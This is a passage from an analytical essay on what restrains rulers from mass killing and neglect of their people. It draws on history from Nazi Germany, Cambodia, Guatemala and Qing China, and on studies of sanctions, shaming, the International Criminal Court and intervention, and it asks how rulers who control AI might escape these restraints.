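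Governments sometimes repress people before they dissent. Davenport (2015), in *Licensing Repression*, describes how governments name a threat in advance and so give themselves permission to use force without the usual consequences, such as losing office. His example is the American campaign against communists from the 1930s to the 1960s. By most accounts the American communists behaved quite tamely, but they wanted to replace the political and economic system, and the government repressed them harshly. So rulers may treat people as a threat because of what those people want, even if they have no means of getting it.

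A ruler who can't lose office doesn't need anyone's permission, and so would have less reason to invent enemies to persuade voters or officials. But that helps only if the ruler knew the enemies were invented.

### Mass killing as a strategy

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino similarly argued that small groups of leaders choose mass killing as a means to their most important goals, usually after gentler methods have failed. Widespread hatred explains little, in his view, because leaders need only a modest number of willing killers and a public that doesn't interfere.

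Guatemala is a good example of violence that serves power. Between 1981 and 1983, its army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages that it suspected of supporting left-wing guerrillas. The massacres became much rarer once the guerrillas had lost most of their civilian support, even though the government was no less hostile to the Maya. A study of 147 wars by Valentino and colleagues linked mass killing to strong guerrillas with popular support, which suggests that many other governments have also killed civilians to weaken guerrillas.

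But killing can be strategic in Valentino's sense even if the victims are harmless, because leaders can pursue a deranged goal in a calculating way. He points out that Nazi leaders pushed Jews to emigrate and considered deporting them to Madagascar before they settled on murder. Strategic calculation explains why they chose killing over expulsion but not why they wanted the Jews gone, and greater security for the regime would not have removed that wish.

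### Soviet prisoners and Jewish workers

During the Second World War, Germany held two groups of people whom its leaders despised and feared. When it came to need their labour badly, it fed one group better but continued to murder the other. Herbert (1993) studied this contrast between economic interest and ideology in *Labour and extermination*, whose subtitle refers to "the primacy of Weltanschauung", or world view, under the Nazis.

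Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By February 1942 it had captured 3.4 million Soviet soldiers, and roughly two million of them were dead, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*. Most died of hunger, cold and disease, though guards also shot many.

The historian Rolf Keller explains in *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004) that German leaders saw no use for Soviet prisoners because they expected to win within months and send their own soldiers back to the factories. Labour ministry officials disagreed, forecasting at least 800,000 vacancies by the end of 1941 even if Germany won. But Hitler didn't want Bolsheviks inside the country and allowed only 120,000 prisoners to work there. In their camps in Germany, the prisoners slept in holes they had dug and ate bark they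 stripped from the trees.

When the quick victory didn't come, Hitler ordered the extensive use of Soviet prisoners in the war economy. In the order, dated 31 October 1941, he acknowledged that they would have to eat properly to work. By then officials had raised rations for prisoners who worked and cut them for those who couldn't, which amounted to a death sentence for the weakest. In December the army high command told employers to heat the prisoners' quarters, let them dry their clothes and serve the daily hot meal in two halves, so that their bodies would get more out of the same food.

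This came too late for most of the men already in captivity, because a government that finds it needs people again can't undo months of starvation. Bremen received 600 prisoners for construction work in October, and 300 of them had died by 8 December. In Germany as a whole, the number of Soviet prisoners at work fell from 225,000 in November to 150,000 in February, when the economy was short of well over a million workers.

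Still, the need for labour made a difference. By the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's figures, about 2 million prisoners died in the first seven months of the war in the east, or about 286,000 a month. Another 1.3 million died in the next 39 months, or about 33,000 a month. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the weakest had already died and the winter ended. According to the museum's *Forced Labor*, death rates rose again in 1943 and 1944, though Germany needed workers more than ever.

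Jewish workers were useful in the same war. According to Mędykowski's *Macht Arbeit Frei?* (2018), a company in the district of Galicia, in occupied Poland, could rent a Jewish prisoner for 0.38 złoty an hour, when a Polish worker cost between 1.2 and 1.5 and a German cost 3. In some workshops that repaired uniforms or saddles for the army, every worker was Jewish. In January 1942, when the SS leader Heinrich Himmler realised he wouldn't get enough Soviet prisoners, he told his camp administration to expect up to 150,000 Jewish workers within four weeks.

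In the same year the SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland. When it emptied a ghetto, it usually kept between 10% and 30% of the people to work. In Częstochowa it kept about 6,000 out of 42,000. From the spring of 1943, being able to work no longer decided who survived. Over two days that November, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews from labour camps around Lublin, many of whom had been making goods for the German army.

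Mędykowski argues that only the SS wanted to destroy the Jews completely, and that the other German organisations were opposed or neutral. Factory managers and army supply officers needed Jewish workers and often tried to keep them, but they didn't have the final say over whether those workers lived. The five-step argument doesn't account for this division, because it treats a ruler and a state as having one set of needs.

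The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the Soviet prisoners were nearly all men of military age, whereas most Jews in Poland were too young, old or ill for heavy work. The Nazi official Josef Bühler said that most of these Jews were unfit for work when he asked, at the Wannsee conference in January 1942, for the killing to begin in his territory. Being unfit for work might explain why the SS murdered children and old people first, but not why it went on to murder the workers it had picked out as fit.

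Labour shortages also differed from place to place. Keller describes a severe shortage inside Germany, while Mędykowski thinks there was not yet a serious one at the time of the Wannsee Conference. Nazi leaders had spent years driving Jews out of Germany and were reluctant to bring them back, even as slaves. They partly relented in 1944. That year they sent about 430,000 Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz, killed roughly three-quarters on arrival, and put most of the others to work.

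Fear also played a part in the Lublin shootings, which Himmler ordered shortly after prisoners revolted at the Treblinka and Sobibór death camps. But those prisoners revolted because the SS was killing them, so the SS had created the threat itself.

Comparing Jewish and non-Jewish Soviet prisoners of war avoids most of these difficulties. The Jewish prisoners were the same age as the others, came from the same army, were held in the same camps, and were as able to work. The Gestapo searched the camps in Germany for Jews and communist officials, and by December 1941 the SS had killed an estimated 20,000 of those found.

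### A regime that told people they were no use

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took over Cambodia in April 1975, depended on its people's labour as much as any modern government has. It emptied the cities, abolished money and planned to pay for industry by exporting rice that people planted by hand. Between 1.5 and 2 million people out of roughly 8 million died before a Vietnamese invasion drove the movement from power in January 1979. Perhaps half were executed, and the rest died of hunger, overwork and disease.

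Being needed protects people only if their ruler believes they are needed. Khmer Rouge officials had a saying for the townspeople they had marched into the countryside: "To keep you is no benefit, to destroy you is no loss." This was false, though it sounds like something a ruler with robots would say. Nobody else could plant the rice, and the regime had closed the borders, so it couldn't bring in replacements as Jamaica's planters once had.

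Most of the victims were no danger to anybody. The Khmer Rouge killed unarmed teachers, Muslims from the Cham minority, nearly all the ethnic Vietnamese who had stayed in the country, and small children. Another of its sayings was that anyone pulling up weeds must pull up the roots. In practice this meant killing a man's family with him, so that nobody would grow up to avenge him. Even when they killed infants, the killers had a threat in mind, though it was 20 years away.

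The regime also used forced confessions to label more people as enemies. At S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to spying for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam, then made them name accomplices, whom the regime arrested in turn. At least 12,000 people were held there, and only about a dozen are known to have survived. Many of the dead were loyal members of the movement.

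Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, quote a slogan that the ruling organisation could not make mistakes. This belief helps to explain why the search for traitors never ended. Anyone who held it had to blame a failed harvest on sabotage, because the plan could not be wrong.

### Counting the dead by motive

Althaus and colleagues also tried to measure how much of history's mass violence came from ideology. They listed 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. The ten worst account for 68% of those deaths, and the researchers considered "ideological fanaticism" a major cause of eight of them. The exceptions were Leopold's Congo, which they attributed mainly to greed, and the First World War.

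They defined fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of those deaths (69%) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16%). The other 15% falls in neither group.

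These figures depend on what counts as an atrocity. Althaus and colleagues were studying intentional harm, so they left out famines they judged unintentional. They excluded 25 to 30 million deaths in British India and about 30 million in Mao's Great Leap Forward, but included Stalin's famine in Ukraine. They also counted every death in the Taiping Rebellion, a nineteenth-century war between China's imperial government and the followers of a self-proclaimed messiah. By their own estimate, only about half of those deaths came from direct violence, and the emperor's armies, which weren't fanatical by the study's definition, did much of the killing.

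The table shows how much the result changes under different choices. It uses 27.5 million deaths for British India, 30 million for the Great Leap Forward and 20 million for the Taiping Rebellion.

| How to count | Fanatical actors | Non-fanatical actors |
|---|---|---|
| As Althaus and colleagues count | 69% | 16% |
| Add both famines, with the Great Leap Forward as fanatical and British India as not | 66% | 22% |
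| Add both famines as non-fanatical | 56% | 31% |
| Add both famines as non-fanatical and move the Taiping Rebellion to that group too | 50% | 38% |

The last row is unfair to Althaus and colleagues, since Mao's faith in his own doctrine was a major cause of the Great Leap Forward. Even so, fanatics account for about half of the deaths, so the finding that they have killed more people than anyone else since 1800 looks fairly safe.

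The meaning of the finding is less certain, partly because the definition of a fanatic includes a readiness to use extreme violence, so a regime that kills millions already partly meets it. The researchers also sorted the deaths by who did the killing, not by why each person was killed. When Stalin had a rival shot, they attributed the death to a fanatical regime, although an unprincipled dictator might have done the same. The 69% is therefore better read as the share of deaths caused by governments and movements with fanatical beliefs than as the share caused by the beliefs themselves.

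In *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) modelled atrocities since 1800 as attempts to gain territory, made worse by hostility between groups. He found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were each associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. If he is right, a doctrine often adds to a selfish motive instead of replacing it.

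The starting date also matters, because a count that began in 1500 would attribute a much larger share of the deaths to greed. Althaus and colleagues estimate that the Atlantic slave trade, the Arab slave trade and the European conquest of much of the Americas each killed more than 15 million people. Most of those deaths came before 1800. Slave traders and conquistadors had many beliefs that justified what they did, but they mainly wanted labour, silver and land.

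In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one critic argues that colonialism and the Mongol conquests happened because one side was far stronger, and would have happened under almost any ideology. The critic's remedy is to spread power more evenly, because nobody can be sure that a benevolent ruler will stay benevolent. The counterargument in the essay's defense is that overwhelming strength can also bring peace, as when the United States dominated the world between about 1990 and 2015, and that whether it brings peace or violence depends on the values of the strong.

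The critic's view is more worrying for people whose ruler has AI, since such a ruler would be stronger relative to them than any conqueror has been. The American example does little to answer that view, because it concerns how often states fought one another, and the American government could still lose elections throughout those years.

Althaus and colleagues attribute 138 million of the 174 million deaths in the count to totalitarian regimes such as those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. These regimes killed people even though they needed them intensely, conscripting enormous armies and driving their populations to produce more steel and grain.

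### Why the motives are hard to separate

Ideology often shapes whom rulers fear. Many Nazis believed that Jews had brought about Germany's defeat in 1918 and would do it again, so they thought of murdering Jewish families as self-defence. In a toast in 1937, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the state by deeds or by thoughts. A ruler who fears thoughts can never feel secure, and better surveillance would make things worse because it would find more people whose thoughts seemed threatening.

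The same act can also serve both a practical aim and a doctrine. Tooze's *Chartbook 453* describes a German plan to starve the entire urban population of the western Soviet Union. The planners remembered Germany's hunger in the previous war and had the "practical" goal of securing its food, but they could consider the plan only because they thought so little of Slavs. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, German troops also shot badly wounded Soviet prisoners to save the army the trouble of caring for them. In both cases, as in Aktion T4, convenience helped to select the victims, and the perpetrators found killing them acceptable because they held them in contempt.

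Historians can reasonably disagree about whether the same killings served power. At the time of Indonesia's massacres of 1965–66, the Communist Party had around three million members and was the army's main rival for power, so the killings look like a ruthless way of removing a competitor. But most of the dead were unarmed villagers, and their killers had learned to see communists as godless monsters, which makes the killings look ideological.

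Cruelty for its own sake is just as hard to isolate, because frightening people is useful. Saddam Hussein's son Uday ran Iraq's Olympic committee and had footballers jailed and beaten when they lost, according to players who later escaped. He seems to have enjoyed it, but he may also have thought it would make them play better.

Althaus and colleagues think sadists and narcissists are mostly self-interested, so other people can often bargain with them, while fanatics treat any compromise as a betrayal. But a ruler who was fully independent of the people would want very little that the victims could offer, and so could be as hard to bargain with as a fanatic.

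### A test for a given atrocity

One can ask what would have made the killing stop, rather than guess what a dead ruler was thinking. Would it have stopped if the victims had been harmless, or if they had been useful? In cases of forced labour and stolen land, one also needs to ask whether it would have stopped if the victims had had nothing worth taking, including their work.

The table gives rough answers for six cases. Each is a judgement about something that didn't happen, or happened only in part.

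| Killing | If the victims had been harmless | If they had been useful | If they had had nothing worth taking | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya villagers, Guatemala, 1981–83 | Mostly stopped | Continued | Continued | Instrumental repression |
| Rubber gatherers, Leopold's Congo | Continued | They were useful | Mostly stopped | Extraction |
| Native Californians, 1850s | Continued | Somewhat fewer deaths | Mostly stopped | Removal for land |
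| Soviet prisoners, 1941–42 | Probably continued | Fell sharply | Perhaps fewer deaths, since Germany wanted their food | Neglect, made worse by ideology |
| Jews in occupied Poland, 1942–43 | Continued | Delayed for some | Continued | Ideological cruelty |
| Cambodians under the Khmer Rouge | Continued | Continued | Continued | Mostly ideological cruelty |

The best evidence comes from cases where one condition changed and the others stayed much the same, as when Germany ran short of labour. Without such a case, the choice of victims can help show whether violence serves power. A government that spares people who surrender is probably worried about resistance. Killing infants is hard to explain that way, unless the government has a very unusual idea of what counts as resistance.

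Another sign is whether the killers let people leave. In July 1944, with the German army retreating on every front, German officials found ships to take about 1,700 Jews off the Greek island of Rhodes and sent them on to Auschwitz by train. These people lived more than a thousand miles from Germany and could not have affected the war. The ships and trains could have carried troops or supplies.

The question about harmlessness is hard to settle, because a ruler can nearly always say that the victims were dangerous and may sincerely believe it. It is better to ask whether the victims could have saved themselves, for example by handing over their weapons, changing sides or going into exile. In Guatemala, some villagers saved themselves by joining the army's civil patrols. Jews in occupied Poland had no such option, and Nazi law counted even those who had converted to Christianity as Jews.

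Guatemala is a less clear-cut case than its row suggests. A UN-backed truth commission found that the army had equated the Maya as a group with the guerrillas and committed acts of genocide against Maya people. Racism made soldiers quick to see a whole village as the enemy. A secure Guatemalan government would have had less reason to kill the Maya, but it might still have treated them badly.

Of the six cases, only the Guatemalan one was clearly violence that a secure ruler would have reason to give up. Not needing workers would have ended the Congo's rubber terror. Neither a secure ruler nor one who didn't need workers would have spared the Jews of Poland, whose deaths were delayed only by the need for their labor. German factory managers insisted on keeping their Jewish workers, some of whom were still alive when the war ended. If robots had been doing those jobs, the managers would have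 had no reason to ask for them.

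## Whether foreign pressure would still restrain an independent ruler

A ruler who needs nothing from his own people may still need things from abroad, such as loans, weapons, advanced chips and buyers for his exports. Foreign governments can threaten to cut these off if he mistreats his subjects, much as Leopold's critics exploited his need for recognition and money. Foreign governments can also threaten to arrest him or to invade.

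A purely selfish ruler would give in to such a threat if

p × L > K,

where p is the chance that foreigners would carry it out, L is what he would lose if they did, and K is what it would cost him to treat people better. Machines that supplied most of what he wanted would reduce L, but they could also reduce K. A ruler who jails opponents because they might overthrow him takes a huge risk by releasing them, whereas a secure ruler could release them fairly safely.

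Food relief would be cheaper still. If a ruler could feed everyone who was hungry for 0.5% of his income, a 10% chance of sanctions that would cost him 6% of it should persuade him to do so. Fairly weak pressure might therefore be enough to end neglect, if foreigners bothered to apply it. But nearly all the evidence comes from rulers who had a good deal to fear at home.

### Why sanctions tend to backfire

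Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose on a country to change its behaviour. Most studies find that rulers under sanctions become more repressive.

Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, studied 157 countries from 1976 to 2001. The study scored killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a scale from 1 to 5 (worst). The table gives Wood's estimates for a country that was not a democracy, had no civil war and already scored 4.

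| Sanctions | Chance of reaching level 5 the next year | Chance of improving to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 53% |
| Mild (US / UN) | 7% / 9% | 47% / 43% |
| Moderate (US / UN) | 10% / 16% | 41% / 33% |
| Comprehensive (US / UN) | 14% / 25% | 35% / 24% |

Wood argues that sanctions frighten rulers because they leave a ruler less money to pay his winning coalition and encourage his opponents. Protests, strikes and riots increased in the year after sanctions began, and rulers answered them with force.

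The figures for comprehensive UN sanctions are based on a handful of cases, such as Southern Rhodesia, Yugoslavia and Iraq. The figures for mild UN sanctions, mostly arms embargoes, come from assuming that each step up in severity has the same effect. When Wood tested each step separately, arms embargoes were not clearly linked to repression. Wood also admits that governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already getting worse, which makes it hard to tell how much of the deterioration the sanctions caused.

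Peksen (2009), in *Better or Worse?*, reached similar conclusions for 1981 to 2000. Broad sanctions did more harm than selective ones, and sanctions by many countries did more harm than sanctions by one. Human rights got worse even when the sanctions were meant to improve them.

After the embargo on Iraq impoverished ordinary people in the 1990s, Western governments moved towards "targeted" sanctions, such as freezing officials' bank accounts. *Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights* tests whether these work better. It compares 60 cases between 1990 and 2021 in which Western governments or the UN imposed sanctions over democracy or human rights with countries that had similar coups, disputed elections, protests and conflicts but were not sanctioned. The sanctioned countries fell 0.06 to 0.08 points relative to the others on a democracy scale from 0 to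 1. Their human rights scores fell too, but those scores were already following a different trend before the sanctions, so that result is less reliable. Outcomes were no better after 2005, when targeted sanctions became common.

Sanctions over other matters, such as drug trafficking or weapons programmes, had no strong effect on democracy or human rights. This fits Wood's explanation, since a ruler can usually give up a smuggling business and stay in office, but may lose power if he holds a free election.

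Not all researchers agree that sanctions backfire. The Weatherhead Center's *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions* describes a study in which von Soest and Wahman found that sanctions meant to promote democracy had a positive effect on it between 1990 and 2010. They concede that years of sanctions did not visibly liberalise Zimbabwe or Belarus.

If sanctions backfire because rulers fear being overthrown, they would not backfire against a ruler whom nobody could overthrow. But they would also lose most of their power over him, because they work mainly by making a ruler worry about losing his supporters. They would still deprive him of imports, unless somebody else sold him the same goods. When the United States restricted trade with Iran in the 1980s, European firms took over much of the oil business that American companies had given up. And if imports ran short, a ruler would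 presumably cut supplies to people he didn't need before cutting his own.

### Aid with conditions

Donors can threaten to withdraw aid from a government that mistreats its people. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov tested whether this improves how governments behave. They used the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which passes from one member state to the next on a fixed timetable. When a country's former coloniser holds the presidency while the EU is setting its budget, that country gets more aid, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Carnegie and Marinov found that human rights and democracy improved in these countries, and they credit the conditions attached to the aid. The improvement faded after the extra aid ended, so the better behaviour seems to have depended on the money.

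Withdrawing aid is riskier. Wood counts the withdrawal of American aid as a mild sanction, and even mild American sanctions were associated with more repression.

In 2025 the United States cancelled about 83% of its aid agency's programmes and closed the agency. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Both donors acted for their own reasons, so decent governments lost money along with brutal ones. If a ruler expects to lose his aid whatever he does, he has no reason to treat his people better in order to keep it. Once a donor has stopped paying, it can no longer threaten to withdraw the money. It is too early to measure the cuts' effect on repression.

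A ruler with robots and plenty of income wouldn't want aid. But most governments in poor countries couldn't build the robots themselves, and might accept conditions in return for access to someone else's.

### Shame and the courts

Publicising a government's abuses costs less than sanctions or aid. Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones*, compared 145 countries between 1975 and 2000, recording whether Amnesty International, two news magazines and the UN's human rights commission had criticised each government. The criticism was not followed by less killing or torture. On a torture scale from 0 to 2, a government that all three sources had criticised scored slightly worse the next year, by about 0.14 points, than a similar government that none had criticised. Political rights tended to improve, though in the main results this could have been chance.

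Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some leaders can pass an election law but can't control their own police. Others hold elections to satisfy their critics and then have opponents beaten so they can win, as Robert Mugabe did in Zimbabwe in 2008. Neither explanation would apply to a secure ruler with obedient machines. He could stop the torture with one order, and he wouldn't need it to win an election.

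Critics also choose their targets unevenly. In 2000, only three of the eleven countries with the worst possible score for political terror were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most.

By contrast, *Shame on You* (2008), a closer study of seven Latin American countries, finds that governments used less repression after critics had condemned them. It covers 873 protests and other challenges to governments between 1981 and 1995. These governments traded heavily with the United States and borrowed from its banks, which may have made foreign criticism harder to ignore. Criticism from a rival can only irritate a government. In 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz proposed naming the street outside China's embassy in Washington after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy in Beijing be given an address on "Snowden Street", as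 Public Seminar recounts. Liu died in custody three years later. Snyder (2019) calls the findings on shaming mixed and the theory behind it even shakier.

The International Criminal Court adds the threat of punishment to publicity, because it can try people for atrocities committed since 2002. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) counted the civilians whom governments and rebels killed on purpose in countries that had had a civil war since 1945. They conclude that the court can deter some governments, and some rebels who want recognition. In OpenGlobalRights' *Running numbers on ICC deterrence*, they explain that the effect on governments depends on whether a country has joined the court and reformed its laws, and whether prosecutors have opened investigations. Killings fell most where local human rights groups were growing.

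An early version of the study estimated that killings fell by 60% on average after a country joined the court. openDemocracy's *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law late* calls the methods behind this figure shaky. The version on OpenGlobalRights adds that killings in many of the countries had already declined in the year or so before they joined, so the court can't have caused that part of the fall. Some governments may also join because they have already crushed their opponents and don't expect to need a massacre. A ruler with perfect surveillance could join for the same reason.

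The International Criminal Court has no police of its own and depends on governments to make arrests. The Philippine government arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to The Hague in March 2025, almost three years after he left office. Vladimir Putin has been under a warrant since 2023 and still governs Russia. Prosecution therefore mainly threatens rulers who might lose power. It can also deter their subordinates, since a colonel may outlive the regime and have to answer for what he did. A ruler who replaced such officers with machines would remove that deterrent too.

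### Armed intervention

Foreign armies have stopped several mass killings. In 1971 Pakistan's army killed at least 300,000 people, and perhaps many more, in East Pakistan (now Bangladesh). About ten million refugees fled to India, which went to war in December and defeated the Pakistani forces there in two weeks. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. Three months later Tanzanian troops captured Uganda's capital and overthrew Idi Amin, whose government had killed perhaps 300,000 people.

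All three countries had their own reasons to fight. India wanted the refugees to go home and was glad to see Pakistan split in two. The Khmer Rouge had been raiding Vietnamese villages, and Amin had invaded Tanzania. Stronger states sided with the killers or didn't much care. The United States supported Pakistan, and China invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, who kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years afterwards.

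This record suggests that neighbours act when a ruler's cruelty affects their own countries. A ruler who used drones to stop refugees from leaving, and who left other countries alone, would give them little reason to intervene. Foreign armies are even less likely to intervene when a ruler neglects his people. American troops went to Somalia in 1992 to protect food deliveries, but Somalia had no government to resist them.

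The war in Libya in 2011 had a stronger humanitarian motive. Muammar Gaddafi's forces were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi when the UN Security Council authorised air strikes to protect civilians. NATO aircraft then helped the rebels win, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argues that the intervention made the war much longer and increased the death toll at least sevenfold. His estimate depends on what Gaddafi would have done in Benghazi, which nobody can know. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and North Korean officials have pointed to his fate as a reason to keep theirs.

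Krain (2005), the best statistical study of the question, is more encouraging than the Libyan case. It examined every genocide and political mass killing under way between 1955 and 1997. Interventions that opposed the killers or helped the victims made the killing less severe on average, while impartial ones had no detectable effect. Opposing the killers did not seem to make matters worse. But there were few such interventions, and governments tend to intervene where they expect to win.

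AI could help both the invader and the ruler. A foreign government that could send drones would lose fewer soldiers, so its voters would have less reason to object to an invasion. But the ruler's AI forces wouldn't run away, as many of Amin's soldiers did before the Tanzanians reached them. If the ruler also had nuclear weapons, foreign governments probably wouldn't invade at all.

### The killings at El Fasher

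Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured El Fasher on 26 October 2025 after a siege and began killing its inhabitants. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days. The World Health Organization reported that more than 460 patients and their companions were massacred at one hospital.

Foreign governments had plenty of warning. The Security Council had demanded an end to the siege in June 2024, and three weeks before the city fell, the International Criminal Court had convicted a militia leader of crimes committed in the same region in 2003 and 2004. When the city fell, fighters filmed themselves shooting prisoners, and within days researchers at Yale University found what looked like bodies and bloodstains in satellite images.

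Foreign governments and international bodies used almost every kind of pressure short of force. The Security Council condemned the RSF, the UN Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry, and the court's prosecutors said they were preserving evidence. The European Union sanctioned the RSF's deputy leader in November, and Britain sanctioned him and three other commanders in December. The RSF announced the arrest of a commander who had appeared in the execution videos, so it cared somewhat about its reputation. It also agreed to a humanitarian truce but kept fighting.

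Pressure on the RSF's suppliers might have done more. UN experts have described as credible the reports that the United Arab Emirates armed the RSF, though the Emirates deny doing so. In November, less than a month after the city fell, the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to an Emirati company. The Emirates badly wanted the chips, but the conditions that the United States announced concerned security and reporting, not Sudan. In terms of the formula, the Emirates' possible loss was large, but the chance that anyone would impose it was small.

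### Three possible worlds

The effect of foreign pressure depends on who controls advanced AI. If several countries had AI of similar strength, each could punish a smaller country's ruler, but that ruler could turn to one of the others, as Iran did when it found European buyers. Powers that compete for allies also tend to overlook what their allies do, as the United States did in 1971. People would have somewhere to flee if one of the powers let them in. A ruler might also see discontented subjects as potential recruits for a rival power, which could give him a reason either to treat them better or to kill them.

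A single dominant power could restrain every ruler except its own, who would face only domestic restraints. With its own chips, food and energy and the strongest army, it would lose almost nothing from a boycott, and no one would dare to invade it. The International Criminal Court wouldn't help either. LSE's *Deterring Atrocities* notes that the United States, Russia, China and India don't take part in it, and in 2025 the American government imposed sanctions on several of its judges.

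A power with no serious military rival could protect people elsewhere if it wanted to. The United States had no such rival in the 1990s. It led bombing campaigns against Serb forces in Bosnia and Kosovo, but in 1994 it opposed reinforcing the small UN force in Rwanda while about half a million people or more were being murdered.

Foreign pressure is most promising against a ruler who depends on a foreign company or government for his AI. Ordinary sanctions reduce a ruler's income but leave him his police. If AI models ran the police, their supplier could disable the models in minutes, or let them answer emergency calls but not track dissidents. If the supplier hosted the models on its own computers, it could also check what the ruler was using them for. Withholding chips would take far longer to have an effect.

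Microsoft applied this kind of pressure on a small scale in September 2025, when it cut an Israeli military intelligence unit off from some of its cloud and AI services after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. According to the newspaper, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first report. A ruler who relied on a foreign AI supplier could also withstand a cutoff if another supplier would take him, or if he had downloaded a model that nobody could switch off.

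The effect would also depend on which machines the supplier disabled. In the mass-killing model, people are in most danger when their ruler fears them but doesn't need them. If the supplier shut down surveillance but left the farm robots running, it could put people in that position, although the ruler would have lost some of his means of killing them. If it shut down the farm robots but left the police drones running, the ruler would need people's work again and could force them to do it. A threat to cut him off would avoid both dangers, as long as he believed it and gave in.

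But suppliers have their own interests. A company that earned billions from a ruler would hesitate to cut him off over a famine. It could also threaten to cut him off unless he cleared a village for a mine or a data centre.

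## Whether conscience, legitimacy and paternalism restrain rulers

A ruler might treat people decently because he thinks he should. That motive could survive even if he needed and feared nobody, so it matters more for a ruler with AI than for earlier rulers. The motive is hard to observe, because nearly every ruler claims to be kind and most have had selfish reasons to behave well some of the time.

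### What would count as evidence

Restraint looks moral if it meant giving up something the ruler wanted, if he could have got away with cruelty, and if he gave the same reasons in private as in public. Goebbels did not meet the last condition when he left alone the bishop who had protested against Aktion T4, because his private reason was to keep up support for the war.

Private papers can mislead too. People flatter themselves in diaries, and a politician with a moral aim may argue for it on practical grounds to win over colleagues who don't share it.

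### Grain for the poor in Qing China

The Qing dynasty ruled China from 1644 to 1912 without elections or a free press. In the eighteenth century it ran one of the largest relief systems in the world. Officials bought grain after the harvest and stored it in county granaries. In spring, when food was expensive, they lent it, sold it cheaply or gave it away. During a drought near Beijing in 1743–44 they fed roughly two million people for months.

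Will and Wong (1991) estimate in *Nourish the People* that in years of heavy distribution, the granaries fed between 2% and 10% of a province's people for two months. Even if half the grain never reached the poor, the granaries could still have fed 5%. The system cost the emperors fairly little, between 0.5% and 2% of the state's revenue by Will and Wong's rough and deliberately cautious estimate.

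They also had selfish reasons to pay. The *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, warned that a government with less than three years' grain in store would not survive. Confucian thinkers saw natural disasters as warnings from Heaven, which could withdraw a dynasty's "mandate", or right to rule. According to *Famine in Imperial and Modern China*, feeding the hungry was essential to keeping that mandate. The Qing emperors were also Manchu conquerors, vastly outnumbered by their Chinese subjects. They had taken Beijing just after rebels, many of them hungry peasants, overthrew the previous dynasty.

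Fear of revolt doesn't fully explain the granaries, though. In 1738 a governor-general, Nasutu, proposed giving grain to the registered poor even after an excellent harvest, when a riot was unlikely, although a household could get at most about a week's food. The emperors' efforts also didn't rise and fall with the danger of revolt. Earlier emperors expanded the granaries during decades of relative peace, whereas the Jiaqing emperor, who came to the throne in 1796 as a major rebellion was breaking out, chose to reduce the state's role. A ruler who cared only about revolt would presumably have done the opposite, but the war also left less money for grain.

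Officials who opposed the granaries complained that state purchases raised prices, harassed sellers and gave magistrates a chance to steal. These objections suggest that the officials did not think the poor should starve, but anyone writing to an emperor who claimed to be the father of his people had good reason to sound kind.

An emperor who sincerely believed in Heaven's warnings could not have made himself feel safe with any army or any number of drones. His belief was therefore different from ordinary political fear, though it was not pure kindness either.

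But it didn't guarantee relief. At least nine million people died in the north China famine of 1876–79. According to *North China famine, 1876-79*, the state was paying to reconquer Xinjiang during the worst years, which made relief harder to fund.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain gave up far more to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. Between 1791 and 1805 its ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and its colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Parliament banned British slave trading in 1807, and the navy spent much of the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade.

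Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Their definition covers only policies that have an explicit moral justification and leave the country's own citizens worse off on balance, with many or most of those citizens aware of this. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost 1.78% of national income a year.

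Taxpayers paid only a small part of that. The patrols, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05% of national income, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09%. Most of the rest was business that British merchants and shippers lost. (The separate items add up to 1.95%, so the total is only approximate.) Lost profits from slave trading count as a sacrifice here because the question is what restrains rulers, and a restrained ruler gives up the profits of cruelty.

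The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape consider this theory discredited because Britain's share of both the slave trade and the sugar trade was still rising. People also knew abolition would cost them money. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose sales in Africa.

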